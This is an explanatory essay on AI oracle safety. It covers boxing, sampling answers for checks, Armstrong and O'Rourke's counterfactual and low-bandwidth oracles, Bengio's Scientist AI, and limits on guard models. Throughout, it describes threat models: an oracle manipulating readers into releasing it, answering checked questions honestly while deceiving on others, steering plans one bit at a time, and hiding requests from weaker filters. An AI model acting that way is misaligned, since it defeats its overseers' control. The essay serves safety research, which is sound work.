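Boxing is meant to protect people outside the box, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered whether an oracle could harm people it simulates inside the box. To predict how people will react to a famine or a new law, a very capable oracle might simulate them in such detail that the simulated people have experiences. A question about a famine could then cause real suffering, and the oracle might delete the simulated people as soon as it had the answer.

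An oracle that compared 100 policies by simulating a million citizens under each would create and delete 100 million people to answer one question. Boxing would not prevent this and might make it harder to notice.

Good predictions may not require this much detail. Pollsters often forecast elections reasonably well without simulating voters' minds, and an oracle might be able to use similar shortcuts. But its makers could not simply forbid it to simulate conscious people, because nobody has a reliable test for which computations are conscious.

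The oracle might also have moral standing. In that case, two of the precautions people would most want to take, confining it and erasing its memories after every answer, could wrong it. The belief that it has moral standing could matter even if it were false. Sotala points out that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child and feel that it deserved its freedom, even while knowing that it could not suffer.

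### What to ask, and how to check the answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between asking an oracle for predictions, such as "What will happen if we cut this tax?", and asking it to solve problems, such as "How can we reduce poverty?" When people ask for a prediction, they choose the plan themselves and the oracle only describes the consequences. If they pose a problem instead, the oracle chooses from a huge number of possible plans, some of which have side effects that nobody thought to rule out.

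That favours predictions, but solutions are often easier to check. A computer can verify a long proof in hours, but people may have to wait ten years to learn whether an economic forecast was right, and by then the forecast may have changed what happened.

In either case, people are safer if they ask specific questions, can check the answers, and can reverse whatever they do as a result. "Which of these twelve compounds will shrink this tumour in mice?" is a much safer question than "How should we reorganise the world economy?" The oracle has only twelve compounds to choose from, a laboratory can test its choice, and no patient is harmed if it is wrong.

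Checking every answer might take too long, so people could check a random sample instead. Suppose they check 1,000 answers and find no errors. If the oracle's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the oracle's answers are wrong.

An error rate of 0.3% would be excellent for most purposes, but it still allows 30 wrong answers in every 10,000, and a single harmful answer from an oracle might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic. A random check of 1,000 answers would miss every catastrophic one about 90% of the time, but somebody who acted on 10,000 answers would have a 63% chance of acting on at least one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, people would have to check about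 three million answers and find no harmful ones.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle can't tell which answers people will check. If it can, it could answer those questions honestly and give harmful answers to the others, and people would learn nothing about the rest from 1,000 correct answers. People could make this harder by choosing the sample at random after the oracle has replied. But they can only sample from questions whose answers they are able to check, and a clever oracle may recognise the ones they can't. Random checking is therefore much better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

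### Safer, but worth building?

In their conclusion, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe their review of control methods as "a generally discouraging exercise". They recommend physical restrictions in every case but do not think these are enough. They warn against naively relying on a simulated world to confine the oracle. Shaping its motives seems more promising to them, but they say researchers would first need to understand AI motivation much better.

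Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless conclude that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI. They think that making an oracle accurate and keeping it contained are strictly simpler problems than making a general AI safe, and that many other precautions work better on an AI that is already in a box. Armstrong's 2013 paper goes further and calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs.

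This argument is convincing if the two AIs have the same abilities and the same goals. An unrestricted AI could manipulate people with words just as an oracle could, and do many other things too. The argument is less convincing as a prediction of what would happen if people built oracles. They might build one sooner, or trust it more, because they believed it was safe.

Bob could accept that an oracle is safer and still refuse to build one, because he thinks a safe oracle would achieve too little. The 2012 paper is about whether an oracle is safer, while the discussion on Arbital is about whether one is worth building.

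The two conflict only where Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom say that the oracle's relative safety is a reason for researchers to steer work on highly intelligent AI towards oracles.

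## Designs that remove the motive to manipulate

An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can earn its reward by working out what will happen or by giving an answer that changes what happens. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail within a month. Depositors who read this may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. This self-fulfilling answer scores as well as foreseeing a failure that would have happened anyway. A cleverer oracle might word its answers so that readers eventually let it out and give it control of its own reward.

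Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that designers might make an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers. A later forum post proposed doing this with a random process that would occasionally delete an answer before anyone saw it. The oracle would act as if it expected the deletion every time. The post recommended this as a standard precaution, except for oracles whose accuracy depends on how readers react.

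In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the idea into a reward rule that doesn't depend on a false belief. They assumed the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, the oracle can find that answer, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give that answer. They proposed two designs that would be safe even in this case.

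### The counterfactual oracle

The simplest precaution is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. This removes its motive to persuade people, but also any motive to be right, so its answers are worthless.

The counterfactual oracle gets around this with a rare random event that Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. When an erasure happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The rule is

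R = I_E × S(F, o)

R is the reward. E is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity people asked about, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a score that compares o with F.

The oracle's average score has to be highest when it reports the expected value of F, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. A common choice of score is −(F − o)². Suppose a share price will be either 40 or 60, with equal chances. An answer of 50 misses by 10 either way and scores −100. An answer of 60 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, for an average of −200.

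Suppose the chance of an erasure is 1%. The oracle's expected reward is 0.01 times its average score when nobody reads the answer, plus 0.99 times zero, so only the unread cases matter. In those cases the answer can't influence F, so the oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Even if it predicts that people will probably read the answer, their reaction can't increase its reward.

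Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network that learned to predict their profits. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people read it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. The network learned only from the unread cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not in the cases where people read the prediction.

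The company earns 6 if nobody reads a prediction, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p if people read a prediction of p. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and when people read that, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for matching the public outcome can predict 10.5. The company then earns 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the prediction is exactly right, and it has raised the profit 75% above the 6 the company would earn if nobody read a prediction.

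Even after perfect training, the counterfactual oracle's public predictions fall about 23% short of the profits that follow, though the reason for the error is harmless. How much the error matters depends on the question. People who ask how many would drown in a flood if nobody warned them want this kind of prediction, but an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn does not.

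The design also needs an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with and that can measure the outcome even when nobody has seen the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the answer is erased, somebody still has to test the treatment. This could be expensive. With a 1% chance of erasure, an oracle would have to answer about 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 graded results.

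People must also resist asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects them to ask, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may itself be self-fulfilling.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts what the oracle can say. People write a list of permitted answers in advance, leaving out anything that might lead to the oracle's release, and it picks one. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one they think could be dangerous.

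Because people always read the answer, they can reward the oracle for results they recognise but couldn't have defined beforehand. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

The drawback is that the answers can be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

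The oracle's reward must also end with each question. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together lead to its release. Separate oracles can create the same danger. Suppose people are confident that all 32 possible 5-bit messages are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of the 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them may get both oracles released. People can avoid this if they are able to check the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second.

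One forum post argued that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could steer events. A string of ones and zeros can encode any plan, so the oracle could answer honestly until people trusted it, then choose answers that led them to carry out its plan. When a reader asked why anyone would request a plan one bit at a time, another replied that a criminal might. The criminal would ask whether a program for taking over the world starts with a 1, then ask about each following bit until the program was complete.

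An oracle that manipulates people patiently has to plan across many questions, and it has no reason to do so if its reward really ends with each one. Limiting the reward this way doesn't stop a criminal from misusing the oracle, because the criminal needs only correct answers.

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs assume that the oracle cares only about the reward its designers have defined. Bob's first objection to Alice was that builders might get the goal slightly wrong. If training produced an oracle that wanted something else, such as to keep running, the counterfactual rule's reward of zero would not stop it from manipulating its readers. A short list of answers would still restrict it.

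### Training a predictor that has no goals

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid this problem by training a predictor, called Scientist AI, that never acquires goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare it to the laws of physics, which describe how an apple falls but have no preference about who is sleeping under the tree.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in detail. Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, and people write text to persuade, sell, comfort and deceive, so a model may pick up human goals along with human knowledge. To prevent this, the paper proposes relabelling the training data to record who said what. "The Earth is flat" would become "this website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The relabelled statement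 is true even though the claim is false, and the predictor has to work out how likely the claim is. If flat-Earth claims became much more common online, an ordinary model might start repeating them, but this predictor would mainly learn about the people who make them.

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, you start with a wide range of possible explanations of the world, give more weight to those that fit the data better, and use the weighted explanations to work out the probability of whatever you want to know. The data stay fixed during training, and what happens after people use a prediction never affects the training. Designers must not reward the predictor for good results in the world, or even choose between saved versions of it by how well they did in use. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours one effect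 over another.

A separate program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each answer is to cause some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require many coordinated errors. To help a plot succeed, for example, a predictor would have to understate the danger of one step after another, and keep its story consistent across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors behave like this, even among those that are equally accurate, and that training has no reason to seek them out. They prove that, at any point in training,

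chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with about the same training error, with each predictor weighted by how often random initial settings would produce it. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

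Those two numbers are made up, and the argument depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but support the claim that C and R are small with less formal reasoning. The claim about C seems more doubtful. Training favours skill at prediction, and a predictor that is good at forecasting schemers must represent scheming in some form. If predictors with that skill tend to have goals of their own, C could be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden schemer would have to either distort many predictions, which would raise its training error, or reveal itself in the written explanations the system uses to reach its answers. They acknowledge that the system might have beliefs it can't express in words.

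Bengio and colleagues also say that their result doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. They measure danger by what a reasoner could infer from the training data, so they can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the outcome. They specify what the relabelling of the data must achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

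### When several answers would come true

An honest predictor still has to account for its readers' reactions. The Scientist AI's designers would ask it what would happen if it announced a particular figure, then repeat the question for other figures, looking for one that would still be correct after people had heard it. For the company above, that figure is 10.5. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to make sure the predictor answers such questions accurately. People only ever announce one figure, so they never observe what the others would have led to.

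In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) prefers this approach to the counterfactual oracle's. People who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong situation. But Heitzig points out that several answers may pass the test. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. An answer of 10% would be correct because it would discourage everyone, and an answer of 90% would be correct because it would bring in money and effort. An answer of 80% would also be correct, though only precariously.

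Scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't determine which of these it should give. If it loses points for squared error, it expects to lose 0.09 with either 10% or 90%, and 0.16 with 80%. It therefore has a reason to avoid 80% but no reason to prefer success to failure. If training had left it with even a slight preference, it could act on that preference here without losing any accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the program that releases answers. That program would follow written rules that outsiders can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values worked out by a fixed procedure. The procedure starts with the value that would result if the oracle gave no answer, then adds the value that would result if people heard that first one. It keeps adding the values that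 would result if people heard any selection of those found so far, until the set stops growing.

In simple cases the result is a range. For the company, it would run from 6, the profit if nobody hears a prediction, to 10.5. This assumes that investors who hear a range react no more strongly than they would to some single figure within it. Heitzig assumes the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, and the procedure then gives values between 10% and 40%, with some gaps. These values ignore the possibility that a confident answer could make the startup succeed. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, which is fairer but of little use to the founder.

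People therefore still have to choose between the two procedures. But they can do so before anyone asks a question, and the oracle has no say in it.

### Guards, attackers and rivals

Fornasiere and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guard that checks the actions of other, less trustworthy AIs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) showed that such guards have limits. Its argument uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message so that it is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. If somebody hides a harmful request in one, a powerful model can open it and obey, while a much faster filter can't tell it from an innocent message. This holds as long as such puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe. The paper also described a setting in which even a filter that runs for longer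 than the model can't tell harmful outputs from safe ones.

They applied this to an earlier version of the Scientist AI proposal. A guard that is weaker than the AI it watches can't block every harmful request. They asked why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all if the guard were equally capable.

The theorems show that models like this can exist. Ball and colleagues accept that their examples behave in contrived ways, but note that attacks on cryptography have often looked contrived before somebody used them. The result matters most when a guard faces an AI that hides things on purpose. A Scientist AI with no goals would have no reason to hide anything in its answers, so the objection is weaker against using it purely as an oracle.

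Misuse is a problem whatever the AI wants. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that gives advice without knowing whether the reader is a defender or an attacker. In one example, the defender and the attacker each choose one of two places to search for treasure, and they split it if they choose the same place. If neither knows where it is, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells both, each gets half.

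They proved that in a large class of such contests, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily work out the attacker's. An AI that publicly tells defenders everything they need therefore helps attackers too. To reduce this problem, the AI can sometimes help only the defender by revealing some facts and withholding others, and its makers can vet the people who use it. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect to restrict access to the Scientist AI, and would not let the public ask it what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

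Mattsson and colleagues also question whether anyone could build the kind of oracle their models assume. If one group can build an oracle, others probably can too. A very capable AI might act on the world directly or try to change the conditions of its confinement. And an oracle that helps defenders more than attackers must already have absorbed some human values. They raise these doubts without trying to prove them. The Scientist AI's designers have an answer to the worry about confinement, which is that a predictor without goals would have no reason to escape, but they have no comparable answer to the worry about rivals.

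### What would be left of Bob's case

If the Scientist AI worked as its designers hope, it would resolve most of Bob's objections about motives. Its builders would not have to specify the goal of only answering questions and keep it stable, because the predictor would have no goals. It would have no reason to manipulate its readers, lie about which of two policies is better, or hide a trap in an AI design it helped write. People could then safely read long answers from it. They could ask it to suggest theorems as well as judge them, which would remove much of what made Alice's one-bit machine useless for MIRI's research.

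Bob could still ask how anyone would use the predictor to save the world. Its designers' most ambitious proposal is to have it guard other AIs, but the safety proof covers only the predictor itself, and Ball and colleagues' theorems apply to guards. People could also ask it how to build a genie. It wouldn't sabotage the design, but they might specify the genie's task badly, and an honest predictor can fail to foresee the consequences. Another group could also build an AI that has goals, and would have a commercial reason to do so if that AI worked faster than people acting on an oracle's advice.
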